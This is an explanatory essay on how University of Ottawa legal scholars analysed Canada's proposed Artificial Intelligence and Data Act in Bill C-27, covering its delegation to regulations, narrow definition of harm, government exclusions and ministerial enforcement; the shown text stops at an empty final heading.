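# The University of Ottawa AI + Society Initiative on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

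## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and who at the University of Ottawa commented on it?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) point out in *Planned Obsolescence* that AIDA would have been the first federal law in Canada on how private companies develop and use AI. It never passed, as the bill was still in committee when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025.

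Over those two and a half years, several legal scholars at the University of Ottawa analysed AIDA in articles, in a report, on a podcast and before a parliamentary committee. Some belonged to the university's AI + Society Initiative, a research program on the ethics and regulation of AI. Others were colleagues at the centre that houses it, and one co-author worked at Harvard. I call them the Ottawa commentators, though they never formed a group with a single position.

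### Three statutes in one bill

A statute is a law that Parliament passes after the House of Commons and the Senate have both debated and voted on the text. Regulations are also binding, but the government makes them under powers that a statute gives it, without another vote in Parliament. The government can therefore change regulations faster than Parliament can change a statute. Liauw and Krishnamurthy draw the same contrast in a footnote, saying that a later government could easily undo a 2019 federal directive on AI, while acts of Parliament tend to last.

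Bill C-27 would have enacted three statutes. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced Canada's privacy rules for the private sector, which date from 2000. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the federal Privacy Commissioner and impose penalties under the new privacy law. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the tribunal's jurisdiction was limited to those two functions, so it would have had no role in cases under the third statute, AIDA. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* links all three to the Digital Charter, a set of policy principles for the digital economy with no legal force of its own.

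The government had introduced earlier versions of the two privacy statutes in 2020 as Bill C-11, which died before the 2021 federal election. AIDA had no earlier version, and Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, writes that it "came as a surprise to many", since the government had held no public discussion or consultation on it. Her evidence includes the prime minister's December 2021 written instructions to the minister, which called for legislation to advance the Digital Charter, with an emphasis on data protection and fair competition online. The instructions mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination and support for research. Scassa also compares AIDA with the privacy statute of 2000, whose core was a code that several interested parties had already worked out together.

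In *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government* (2023), Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau also treated AIDA as an unexpected part of the bill. Geist complained in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate…* that the bill "never received a full public consultation".

The government's decision to regulate AI was less surprising than its decision to do so in a separate statute. In November 2020 the Privacy Commissioner had published proposals for regulating AI, which the Library of Parliament cites, but these were recommendations for reforming privacy law. The idea of a federal data commissioner went back to 2019, when, as Scassa notes, the government had in mind an official who would oversee rules for large digital companies. A reader of these documents could have expected some AI provisions in a privacy statute, but not a general AI law with its own offences.

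### What companies would have had to do

AIDA had only 41 sections. Most set out companies' duties and the minister's powers to enforce them. Three others created general criminal offences. The last let the cabinet decide when the act would take effect, so a final vote alone would not have brought any duty into force.

The act defined an AI system broadly, as technology that works at least partly autonomously and processes data about human activities to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. It imposed duties on people and companies that dealt with such systems in international or interprovincial trade. It did not apply to federal government institutions. A person was "responsible" for a system if they designed or developed it, made it available for use, or managed its operation, so one system could have several responsible persons.

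Scassa sorts the duties by what they covered: anonymized data, AI systems generally, and high-impact AI systems.

Anonymized data is personal information with identifying details removed. Anyone who processed such data for an AI system, or supplied it for that purpose, would have had to set up measures governing how they anonymized, used and managed it. This duty would have applied regardless of how risky the AI system was.

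Under section 7, a firm selling résumé-screening software to employers in several provinces, for example, would first have had to assess whether its product was a high-impact system. The criteria were to come from regulations that the cabinet had not written. If the firm concluded that the product was not high-impact, it would only have had to keep a record of its reasons. Assessing systems and keeping these records were nearly all that AIDA required of the makers of AI systems in general.

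If the firm concluded that the product was high-impact, the main duties began. Under section 8 it had to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate two kinds of risk, harm and biased output. The act defined both:

- Harm covered injury to a person's body or mind, damage to their property, and financial loss. In each case the victim had to be an individual.
- Biased output meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that treats a person adversely and without justification on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, or on a combination of those grounds. The differential treatment could be direct or indirect. Output meant to prevent or reduce a group's disadvantage did not count.

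This definition covered indirect differentiation, so screening software that ranked women lower without justification would have produced biased output even if it had no data on applicants' sex.

Section 9 required the firm to monitor whether people complied with its mitigation measures and whether the measures worked. Section 10 required it to keep records describing all these measures in general terms, along with the reasons for its section 7 assessment. Neither section required the firm to send anything to the government routinely, so it would have kept the records until the minister asked for them.

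Under section 11, the firm had to publish a plain-language description of the system on a public website, covering its intended use, what it was supposed to produce and how the firm was mitigating the risks. Anyone who managed the system's operation had to publish a similar description of its actual use. Under section 12, a person responsible for a high-impact system had to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if its use caused material harm or was likely to. The act left "material harm" to be defined by regulation, and Scassa observes that the person responsible would have judged whether it had occurred.

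### Orders, penalties and offences

The minister could order a company to hand over its records. The minister could also order an audit at the company's expense if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken one of the duties, and then require it to act on the findings. The minister could order those responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or offering it if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also require a company to publish information, except confidential business information, and could file an order in the Federal Court, which made it enforceable as an order of that court. The minister could delegate these powers, but not the power to make regulations, to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the minister's own department.

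AIDA provided for two kinds of sanction, administrative monetary penalties and criminal prosecution. Administrative monetary penalties are fines that an official can impose without a criminal trial, and the act left nearly all the rules for them to regulations. According to the Library of Parliament, a company prosecuted for breaking any of the duties in sections 6 to 12 faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. The company could defend itself by showing that it had exercised due diligence.

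The general offences carried heavier penalties and applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. It would have been a crime to possess personal information for use in an AI system, knowing or believing it came from an offence. It would also have been a crime to make a system available without lawful excuse, knowing it was likely to cause serious harm to a person or substantial damage to a person's property, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm or damage then occurred. A third offence was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if that loss occurred. Companies faced fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals faced up to five years less a day in prison.

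### From tabling to the end of the session

According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the House began debating the bill in November 2022 at second reading, the stage at which members vote on a bill in principle. On 24 April 2023 the House approved the bill in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and referred it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The committee held 34 meetings on it between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024.

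The committee never sent the bill back to the House. Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which ended the session and killed the bill. Stevenson and da Mota write in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that AIDA died without producing a single enforceable rule.

### The initiative and the commentators

The University of Ottawa announced the AI + Society Initiative on 28 January 2020, with a gift from the Canadian bank Scotiabank. The university describes the initiative as a research program. Its work has four streams: inclusion, regulation, health and the environment. The initiative developed within the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, an older and much larger body of more than 150 researchers and students from several faculties. Many people at the Centre have no particular tie to the initiative, so their views on AIDA are not necessarily the initiative's.

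Florian Martin-Bariteau directs both. The University of Ottawa's launch announcement, *AI + Society Initiative*, lists Michael Geist and Teresa Scassa in the research team, and the university also names them, with Martin-Bariteau, among the leads of the regulation stream. Scassa's link to the initiative is the best documented in connection with AIDA, since the first note of the *Canadian Bar Review* article acknowledges the initiative's support. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reported that Scassa also sat on the federal government's AI advisory council. She notes that the council's mandate did not include advice on regulation, so her membership did not make her one of AIDA's designers.

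The University of Ottawa lists Céline Castets-Renard among the Centre's faculty, but she does not appear in the initiative's launch team or among the leads of its regulation stream. Vivek Krishnamurthy directed CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the Centre, and wrote its report on AIDA with Melissa Liauw, a law student and intern. The clinic published the report and its recommendations in its own name. Maroussia Lévesque, Martin-Bariteau's co-author, came from outside the University of Ottawa. She was a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (Lévesque, 2025), the Canadian think tank that published their article.

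| Commentator | Post during the debate | Tie to the initiative | Main work on AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Scassa | Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy | Research team; co-lead of the regulation stream | Article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, 2023; committee testimony, 26 October 2023 |
| Florian Martin-Bariteau | University Research Chair in Technology and Society | Director | Podcast interview, August 2022; article with Lévesque, April 2023 |
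| Maroussia Lévesque | Affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Co-author of its director | Article with Martin-Bariteau, April 2023 |
| Michael Geist | Canada Research Chair in Internet and e-Commerce Law | Research team; co-lead of the regulation stream | Podcast and online posts; committee testimony, 26 October 2023 |
| Céline Castets-Renard | University Research Chair on Accountable Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context | Colleague at the Centre | Committee testimony, 5 December 2023 |
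| Vivek Krishnamurthy and Melissa Liauw | Director of CIPPIC; student intern | Clinic at the Centre | *Planned Obsolescence*, 2023 |

The initiative sometimes publishes in its own name. In February 2025, it released a policy brief on AI and elections with IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, according to the University of Ottawa. There is no sign of a similar statement on AIDA. The initiative's news from May 2024 to October 2025 contains none, although most of the debate took place before that period. Each work in the table presents the views of its authors or, in one case, of the clinic. The University of Ottawa's news coverage of testimony by Geist and Scassa described them as members of the Centre and did not mention the initiative.

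The commentators also responded to the bill at different stages. Geist interviewed Martin-Bariteau on the *Law Bytes* podcast within about two months after the bill was tabled, when there was little to discuss beyond its text. Liauw and Krishnamurthy could also draw on the companion document of March 2023, in which the minister's department explained how it meant AIDA to work. By the time Geist and Scassa testified, the minister had told the committee which amendments the government was considering. Castets-Renard appeared a week after the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote to the committee again about changes to the bill.

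## Why did they object to leaving so much to later regulations?

Scassa, Geist (2023), Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau, and Liauw and Krishnamurthy all objected that the government was asking Parliament to pass AIDA before its most important terms existed. Some politicians agreed. In the House of Commons on 7 March 2023, Elizabeth May of the Green Party read out part of the bill's definition of a high-impact system, a system that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in ...". Nobody had written those regulations. "When will we know what the bill means?" May asked, according to openparliament.ca, a website that republishes the debates.

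Nearly every statute leaves some matters to regulations, so the objection depends on which matters AIDA left open and whether Parliament could reasonably have settled them itself.

### What the cabinet and the minister would have decided

In the *Canadian Bar Review*, Scassa listed what was missing from the bill. The cabinet, acting formally as the Governor in Council, would have made most of the regulations, and the minister the rest. The table follows Scassa's list and adds one item, section 36(a), from the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022).

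| Section | Who would make the regulations | What the regulations would settle |
|---|---|---|
| 3(3) | Cabinet | Which further government departments and agencies would fall outside the act |
| 29(4) | Cabinet | Nearly all of the scheme for administrative monetary penalties |
| 36(a) | Cabinet | What counts as a justification when a system treats someone adversely on a prohibited ground |
| 36(b) | Cabinet | The criteria for a high-impact system |
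| 36(c) | Cabinet | Measures for handling anonymized data, mitigating risks and monitoring the mitigation |
| 36(d) | Cabinet | How to assess whether a system is high-impact |
| 36(e) | Cabinet | What counts as material harm |
| 36(f) and (g) | Cabinet | Auditors' qualifications, and further bodies that could receive information from the minister |
| 37 | Minister | Record-keeping, the timing and content of public descriptions, notices of material harm, and the publication of other information on the minister's orders |

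The penalty scheme was the part of the Act with the least detail. Under section 29, a person found to have committed a violation would owe a penalty, which was meant to promote compliance and not to punish. The cabinet would have decided almost everything else: which breaches were violations, how serious each one was, what defences a company had, how much it would pay (section 29 set no maximum), who could impose the penalty and how a company could appeal.

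Other parts of AIDA were much more complete. Parliament would have voted on the duties themselves, the prohibited grounds of discrimination, the criminal offences and the maximum fines on conviction, rather than leaving them to regulations.

But the bill's main duties would have applied to no system until the cabinet wrote criteria for high-impact systems. Section 36 provided that the cabinet "may" make regulations, but it did not require them or set a deadline.

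### A hiring tool under the bill as tabled

In a long critique of AIDA, Sookman (2023), a privacy and technology lawyer, set out each duty in the bill's own wording. The phrase "in accordance with the regulations" recurs, and at each of those points the company in the earlier example, which sells résumé-screening software to employers in several provinces, would have had to wait for the regulations to learn what the duty required.

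The bill did not describe the measures the company would need for handling anonymized records of past applicants if it trained its tool on them. It also gave neither the criteria for assessing whether the tool was high-impact nor a method for applying them, although most of the other duties depended on that assessment.

If the tool was high-impact, the bill did not specify which tests for biased output to run, on what data, or how large a gap between groups would call for a correction. Deciding whether a gap was justified was harder. Suppose the tool gives lower scores to people with long breaks in employment, and women have more of these breaks than men. This would be biased output unless it was justified. An employer might reply that recent experience matters in the job, but section 36(a) left the cabinet to decide whether that reason was good enough.

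The bill also did not state how often or by what method the company should monitor its mitigation measures. It was more specific about public descriptions, leaving only the timing, the manner and any extra items for the minister to decide.

A qualified applicant who missed out on a job because of the tool might have suffered an economic loss, but the bill gave no test for when such a loss became material harm that the company had to report. The bill specified the maximum fine on conviction for breaking any of these rules, but not the administrative penalty.

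Some of this detail could have gone into a statute. Sookman describes a 2021 New York City law that prohibits employers from using AI hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. New York's legislators had an easier job because they were regulating a single use of AI, while AIDA was meant to cover lending, health care, driving and much else. A general law could not have given every industry its own test for bias, but it could have specified whether hiring tools were covered.

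The company would have known the rules before it had to comply. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which appeared six days after May's question, set out ISED's plan for six months of consultation on the regulations, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the drafts and three more before the first set took effect. ISED expected no duties to apply before 2025. It also named systems that screen people for employment among those "of interest", so the company could have guessed that its tool would be high-impact. The uncertainty was a more serious problem for members of Parliament, who had to vote before work on the regulations began.

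### Was this "agile" regulation?

The preamble to Bill C-27 called for "an agile regulatory framework". The term "agile" comes from software development, where a 2001 manifesto urged programmers to value responding to change over following a plan. In Scassa's reading, the government tried to achieve agility by leaving core terms to regulations and keeping oversight in the minister's office. She argues that neither makes regulation agile.

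She judges agility against a 2020 World Economic Forum report, which describes agile regulation as a cycle of learning and adaptation as a technology develops. This approach favours guidance, standards and codes of practice, which are easier to revise than binding rules. It also uses regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator works with companies as they try out new products. Canada's securities regulators have a sandbox, and Norway's data protection authority set one up for AI.

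These methods usually need a regulator that can experiment, measure the results and change course. AIDA did not create a separate regulator, since the commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department. It let the minister issue guidelines but did not provide for codes of practice, although the privacy statute in the same bill did.

Standards might have filled part of the gap. The 2021 federal budget provided $8.6 million over five years for AI standards, and Scassa thought regulations could adopt standards on anonymizing data or on auditors' qualifications. But she saw little evidence that civil society or the public were represented in the bodies that write standards.

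Scassa concludes that AIDA "simply shifts the responsibility for establishing legal norms from legislation to regulations". She put it more sharply in an earlier blog post, which Sookman quotes, writing that "'agile' should not be confused with slapdash".

I find this convincing as an objection to the label, but less so as an objection to regulations themselves, because their speed is a real advantage when technology changes quickly. The Government of Canada also promised to develop and evaluate regulations with outside groups "on a regular cycle", which is close to what Scassa wanted. However, the bill's sections on regulations did not require such evaluations, so a government could have used AIDA in an agile way or made one set of regulations and never reviewed them.

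Scassa also warned that the government might never make key regulations. She cited Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, which includes a private right of action that would let people sue violators. She wrote in 2023 that this right could not take effect without regulations and that the government had still not drafted them.

Undrafted regulations only partly explain that case. The cabinet had chosen 1 July 2017 as the starting date for the right, then suspended it a few weeks beforehand after businesses and charities objected. The precedent is therefore better evidence of a slightly different risk, that a cabinet will decide not to bring an unpopular part of a statute into force. AIDA carried the same risk because its final section let the cabinet choose when the act would take effect.

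### Democratic control

Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau called AIDA a blank cheque in their article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation. They argued that the undefined regulations, together with a weak enforcer, would give "far too much power to the executive". The minister would write the rules and also be "the de facto judge, jury and executioner". They thought this undermined the bill's legitimacy and gave businesses as much reason to worry as the public. The government would fill in the act's details after the vote, with limited democratic oversight, and until then nobody could be certain of their rights and obligations.

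The claim about the minister is a little too strong. The cabinet, not the minister alone, would have written the more important regulations, and public prosecutors would have decided whether to bring charges. But the minister's department would have supported the drafting, so the difference would have been smaller in practice. The point about Parliament still holds, because members would have had no vote on which AI systems the bill covered once it passed.

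Sookman reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons. The Ottawa commentators mostly feared that AIDA would protect people too little. Sookman shared some of that concern but also feared that it would restrict innovation, because the bill set almost no limit on what the cabinet could regulate. Its definition of harm had no minimum, so in his example it could reach a robot vacuum cleaner that knocked over a flower pot. He thought the definition of an AI system might even cover basic cruise control.

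Sookman was also more specific about what Parliament would lose. The public might get about 60 days to comment on draft regulations, which he considered a poor substitute for debate in the House and study in committee. The government also planned an earlier round of consultation, but ministers are free to ignore what they hear. He thought Parliament should decide, for example, how far to restrict AI-generated disinformation, given the effect on free expression, and how to treat AI systems trained on copyrighted work.

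None of this made the bill unconstitutional. Sookman accepted that the Supreme Court of Canada allows Parliament to delegate very broad powers. But like Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau, he argued that Parliament should not use this freedom to avoid deciding the main questions.

### The missing definition

Liauw and Krishnamurthy compared AIDA, which defined nine terms, with the European Union's draft AI Act, which defined 44. The EU terms included "training data" and "validation data", the data used to build a system and to check it. They argued that definitions matter especially in a technical field, because people rely on them to work out what a law requires.

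The count is only a rough measure, since the EU draft was a much longer law and a definition can be useless, as AIDA's definition of a high-impact system was. The EU draft's contents are more informative. It sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product already subject to certain EU safety rules, or if its use appeared on a list attached to the act. That list included software for recruiting workers, so the maker of the hiring tool could have found its answer there.

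The EU later enacted its law, as Sookman (2024) noted while AIDA was still in committee. The EU law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted AIDA itself to define high-impact systems, and proposed that these should be systems with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". This definition would not have helped much, because it largely repeats the term and does not mention physical safety. Their better request was for Parliament to give legal force to the considerations ISED had listed in the companion document by moving them into the act. A small business would then not have had to consult an act, regulations and an explanatory paper to find out whether the law applied to it.

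### The government's reasons

The Government of Canada said that defining high-impact systems in regulations would let it identify the right systems precisely, stay compatible with foreign rules, including the EU's, and update the criteria as the technology changed. It hoped this would avoid "undue impacts on the AI ecosystem".

In *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward*, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute agreed with the government that specifics should be left to regulations, because technology moves faster than lawmaking. The institute added that the government would have to set ambitious timelines for the regulations and keep to them.

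These reasons hold for much of the table above. Parliament does not need to vote on the format of a company's records or the qualifications of an auditor, and methods for testing bias will keep changing. A fixed list of AI uses from June 2022 could also easily have missed general-purpose chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after Champagne tabled the bill. Even a penalty scheme set by regulation has a precedent in the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which Sookman uses as a comparison.

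The government has made more than 35 regulations under that act for particular products, but Parliament wrote the central test into the statute. A product is a danger to health or safety if it poses an unreasonable hazard in normal or foreseeable use and may reasonably be expected to kill someone or damage their health. The government can add detail as products change, within limits Parliament has set. AIDA gave the cabinet no comparable test for deciding which AI systems were high-impact.

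The government's reasons do not explain this omission. A statute can set general criteria and leave the precise rules to regulations. As Liauw and Krishnamurthy pointed out, compatibility with Europe was, if anything, a reason to include a definition. The European text was still changing in March 2023, so there was a case for keeping the Canadian one adjustable. But the EU draft already combined a list in the act with criteria for adding to it, which, as Sookman noted, AIDA lacked. The same arrangement would have dealt with changes in technology.

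Nor was the government short of criteria. The companion document listed seven factors for deciding whether a system was high-impact:

- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights
- the severity of the potential harm
- the scale of use
- the nature of any harm that had already occurred
- whether people could realistically opt out
- imbalances in the economic or social circumstances, or the age, of those affected
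- how well another law already covered the risk.

These would have needed some redrafting to work in a statute, but they would have given Parliament something to debate and the courts a standard for judging regulations. In a companion document, they had no legal force. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, dismissed the whole companion document as marketing that did not answer the main criticisms.

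The minister later gave up part of the government's position. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's marked-up copy of his November 2023 amendments, shows the definition moving from regulations to a schedule of uses in the act. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the definition belonged in regulations. However, Sookman (2023) objected in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that the key obligations would still depend on regulations.

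The critics disagreed about the remedy. Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted to amend the bill, while Scassa recommended scrapping it and holding a proper consultation, and Geist also wanted the government to start over. Sookman suggested a compromise in his committee testimony. According to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told*, he praised a British private member's bill that would let a minister regulate AI, but only under principles written into the statute and with Parliament's approval of each set of regulations. Such a system could have kept most of the flexibility the government wanted, though updates would have been slower.

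## What did they say was wrong with the bill's scope and enforcement?

Better regulations could not have solved every problem that the Ottawa commentators saw in AIDA, because the definition of harm, the exclusion of government bodies and the minister's role as enforcer were written into the bill itself.

### Harm to individuals and harm to groups

AIDA's definition of harm covered "physical or psychological harm to an individual", "damage to an individual's property" and "economic loss to an individual". Scassa objects that this wording leaves out harm to groups and communities. She argues that when a biased system keeps turning away members of the same group, the results can include continued poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement.

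Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through the résumé-screening tool from the earlier example, and it shortlists 300 men but only 200 women. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so anyone with the full results could see that the tool was probably biased.

It is much harder to prove what happened to any one of the 800 women it rejected. At the men's success rate, about 100 more women would have made the shortlist, so the chance that a particular woman was rejected because of bias is roughly one in eight. If she sued for lost income, she would normally have to show that bias was more likely than not the reason. She would also need the other applicants' results, which the company would probably keep confidential. Scassa makes the same point without numbers, noting that some biases are more evident in their collective impact.

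The Government of Canada replied that AIDA dealt with collective harm through its rules on biased output, which required companies to assess and reduce the risk of bias before releasing a high-impact system. It gave the example of a lender that considers applicants' income. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it is also relevant to credit, so the lender could justify using it unless the system amplified the correlation.

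This reply works fairly well for the hiring tool, because the company could hardly have tested for biased output without comparing groups of applicants. It works less well for harm that does not follow a prohibited ground of discrimination. Poverty is not a ground in the Canadian Human Rights Act, so if a system treated poor neighbourhoods worse, its output would have counted as biased only if the pattern also followed race or another listed ground.

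Some collective harms have no identifiable victim. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a Toronto think tank, warned that AI systems might damage democracy or the environment (Hemmadi, 2023, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work—or a do-over*). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield was concerned about markets in which autonomous systems do much of the buying and selling. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, she argued that AIDA treated AI like a consumer product and so missed this kind of problem. For example, a trading program might be safe for each customer, but thousands of similar programs could make the market unstable.

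The federal government could have used broader wording from its own Directive on Automated Decision-Making. This 2019 policy for federal departments covers a system's effects on the rights, well-being and economic interests of individuals and communities, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. Companies would have needed guidance on how to measure such effects, but the government was already asking its own departments to consider them.

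### Discrimination as a risk

AIDA was a form of risk regulation, which tries to prevent harm rather than compensate people afterwards. Scassa draws on Margot Kaminski, an American law professor who gives several reasons why this approach suits AI. Harms from AI can be hard to quantify, and rules that apply in advance can improve a system's design for everyone before anyone has to sue. Scassa adds that lawsuits over AI are likely to be expensive, because victims must prove what caused their loss even though the software is complex and the company may claim trade secrets.

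Kaminski also warns that risk regulation is not neutral. A government that treats discrimination as a risk expects some of it to occur and weighs it against the benefits of the technology. Even severe harm to individuals can then seem acceptable if society gains enough. Scassa applies this to AIDA, which came from a government eager to expand the AI industry. She concludes that the bill accepted harm and bias in exchange for innovation, up to the undefined point at which a system became high-impact. The EU's draft act, by contrast, banned some uses of AI outright.

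Human rights laws would still have prohibited discrimination, and AIDA would have added duties to prevent bias in high-impact systems. Scassa's criticism is stronger for other systems, because AIDA would not have required their makers to reduce bias.

Brenda McPhail of McMaster University raised this problem before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, presenting a brief written with Jane Bailey of the University of Ottawa and Jacquelyn Burkell of Western University. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2023), McPhail gave the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. McPhail called these systems mundane but said they can affect whether someone views the world with tolerance or prejudice. McPhail wanted the act to address bias in less obviously important systems too, with duties in proportion to the risk.

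Kaminski also warns that risk regulation works best on problems a regulator can quantify, such as how much of a chemical a factory may release, and can hide harms that are harder to measure. Scassa thinks AIDA made this mistake by concentrating on quantifiable harm. That is only partly right, because AIDA also covered psychological harm, which is often very hard to quantify.

### Government, defence and the police

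AIDA exempted federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

Scassa objected that the defence exclusion did not depend on whether a system was military. In 2020 the Department of National Defence contracted for an AI application to help with hiring, and news reports later said the department had skirted federal rules in using it. AIDA would have excluded a tool like this as well as any weapons system. The EU's draft exempted only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, so an ordinary recruitment tool would not have qualified.

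The exclusions also affected suppliers differently depending on which department they sold to. Scassa thinks AIDA would presumably have applied to a company selling hiring software to an ordinary federal department, though not to the department itself. A department that built its own tool would also have had no duties under the act. But after the bill had died, Scassa told MPs that AIDA had not applied to those who supplied AI systems to the defence department or the security establishment (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*).

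Liauw and Krishnamurthy were more concerned about the police. Their example was Clearview AI, whose facial recognition software matches a photograph against a huge database of faces. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, secretly used the software, and the Privacy Commissioner concluded in 2021 that this had violated the federal Privacy Act. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making had not prevented this use.

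Liauw and Krishnamurthy argued that AIDA left the federal government's use of AI "entirely unregulated". This is an exaggeration, because they acknowledged that the directive imposed some constraints, and the Privacy Act applied to the police. But the commissioner's finding came after the police had used the software. If AIDA had covered the police and treated facial recognition as high-impact, the police would have had to assess the risks, and the public could have read a description of the system.

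### What the constitution required

Under Canada's constitution, Parliament can regulate trade between provinces and with other countries, while the provinces control most local business. AIDA's first purpose was therefore "to regulate international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems", as Deeth Williams Wall's copy of the bill shows.

Scassa suggests asking two questions to decide if the act applied to a company: did it operate for profit, and did it have customers in Canada outside its home province or country? A foreign company with Canadian customers would have had to comply. But a Nova Scotia company that built hiring software only for employers in that province would not have, even if the software was biased.

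David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, thought the resulting gaps would be large. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he told MPs that Parliament had very little jurisdiction over a computer science researcher at the University of Toronto or a small company that decided to use AI in its own province. Scassa concluded that the provinces would have to write rules for local activity and for their own governments, which Parliament could not regulate.

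AIDA's second purpose was to prohibit conduct that might cause serious harm. This language points to Parliament's power over criminal law, which extends to local activity. Scassa still considers trade central to the bill and thinks its offences also depended on trade across borders. This seems right for the offences of breaching a company's regulatory duties. But the text put no such limit on the three general offences, and the Government of Canada described them as completely separate from those duties.

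It is less certain that the duties themselves had to stop at cross-border trade. The federal privacy statute of 2000 also rests on the trade power, but it applies to commercial activity within a province unless the province has a similar law. Scassa explains that the government could not simply copy this arrangement because the privacy statute covers commercial exchanges of data, whereas AIDA regulated design work inside companies, often long before any sale. A broader AI law would also have risked a court challenge. Quebec announced a challenge to the privacy statute in 2003 but later abandoned it, so the statute's constitutional basis remained unsettled.

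Excluding federal institutions was a choice, because Parliament can regulate the federal government and had already done so in the Privacy Act. Scassa attributes the exclusion to a Canadian habit of writing separate laws for the public and private sectors, often under different ministers. The EU's privacy law covers both sectors, and Quebec reformed its rules for both in one 2021 bill. The constitution did not require a blanket exemption for National Defence either.

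### A commissioner inside the department

On enforcement, Scassa points out that the AI and Data Commissioner would have had no security of tenure, as an official in the minister's department. The journalist Erica Ifill told the committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that the commissioner's powers would also have depended on the minister's discretion. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, has an independent office and reports to Parliament.

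The bill also provided for an advisory committee, but it set no rules for the committee's membership and let the minister decide whether to publish its advice. Scassa thought the committee might add no more than a "gloss" of independence.

The commentators' main concern was a conflict of interest. ISED's job includes attracting investment, promoting innovation and increasing Canada's share of global trade, and its minister was responsible for supporting the AI industry. By March 2023 the government had allocated $568 million to its national AI strategy. An order to stop using a system might therefore have harmed a company the department wanted to see grow. Liauw and Krishnamurthy cited 2014 OECD guidance, which recommends keeping regulators at arm's length from government and not giving them conflicting goals.

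Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau argued that businesses too needed an independent regulator, to protect them from "the political whims of the government of the day". A minister could be too harsh on an unpopular foreign company as easily as too lenient with a Canadian one.

The government said it wanted the same minister to direct policy and enforcement in the early years because AI was changing quickly and decisions about enforcement would affect policy. It added that creating the commissioner's role in the act would separate enforcement from ISED's other work. A senior official also told Hemmadi that not every regulator reports to Parliament, citing the commissioners of competition and patents, who both have links to ISED.

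The Competition Commissioner has ties to ISED but still has some independence, because the Competition Act gives the commissioner powers directly and a separate tribunal decides many of the most important cases. AIDA as tabled offered neither safeguard, though the minister later proposed changes to the AI and Data Commissioner's powers. The government's argument for keeping policy and enforcement close together is a reason for them to share information, but not for the minister to control individual cases.

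### How an investigation would have started

Even an independent commissioner would have had trouble finding violations under AIDA. Scassa notes that the minister needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that a company had broken the rules before acting. In Canadian law, this means credible evidence that goes beyond suspicion but falls short of proof.

To obtain a company's detailed records, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output. Section 13 let the minister demand general records without those grounds, including the company's reasons for deciding whether a system was high-impact. But a company that described its bias tests in general terms could look compliant even if the tests were poor.

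AIDA did not let individuals or groups file complaints, even though they were the most likely to notice a problem, and it did not require anyone to investigate complaints. It gave victims no right to compensation. A rejected job applicant could have written to the minister, but the minister would have had no duty to respond. Andrey also asked how the public could complain and what powers the commissioner would have to investigate proactively.

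The applicant might still have complained to a human rights commission, but the Government of Canada acknowledged that people may never know that an AI system has discriminated against them. This was one of its reasons for proposing AIDA, and it is a good argument for making companies test their systems in advance and for routine inspections. The government instead planned to focus on education and voluntary compliance in the first years, and the administrative penalties would have had to wait for regulations.

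### What the critics wanted instead

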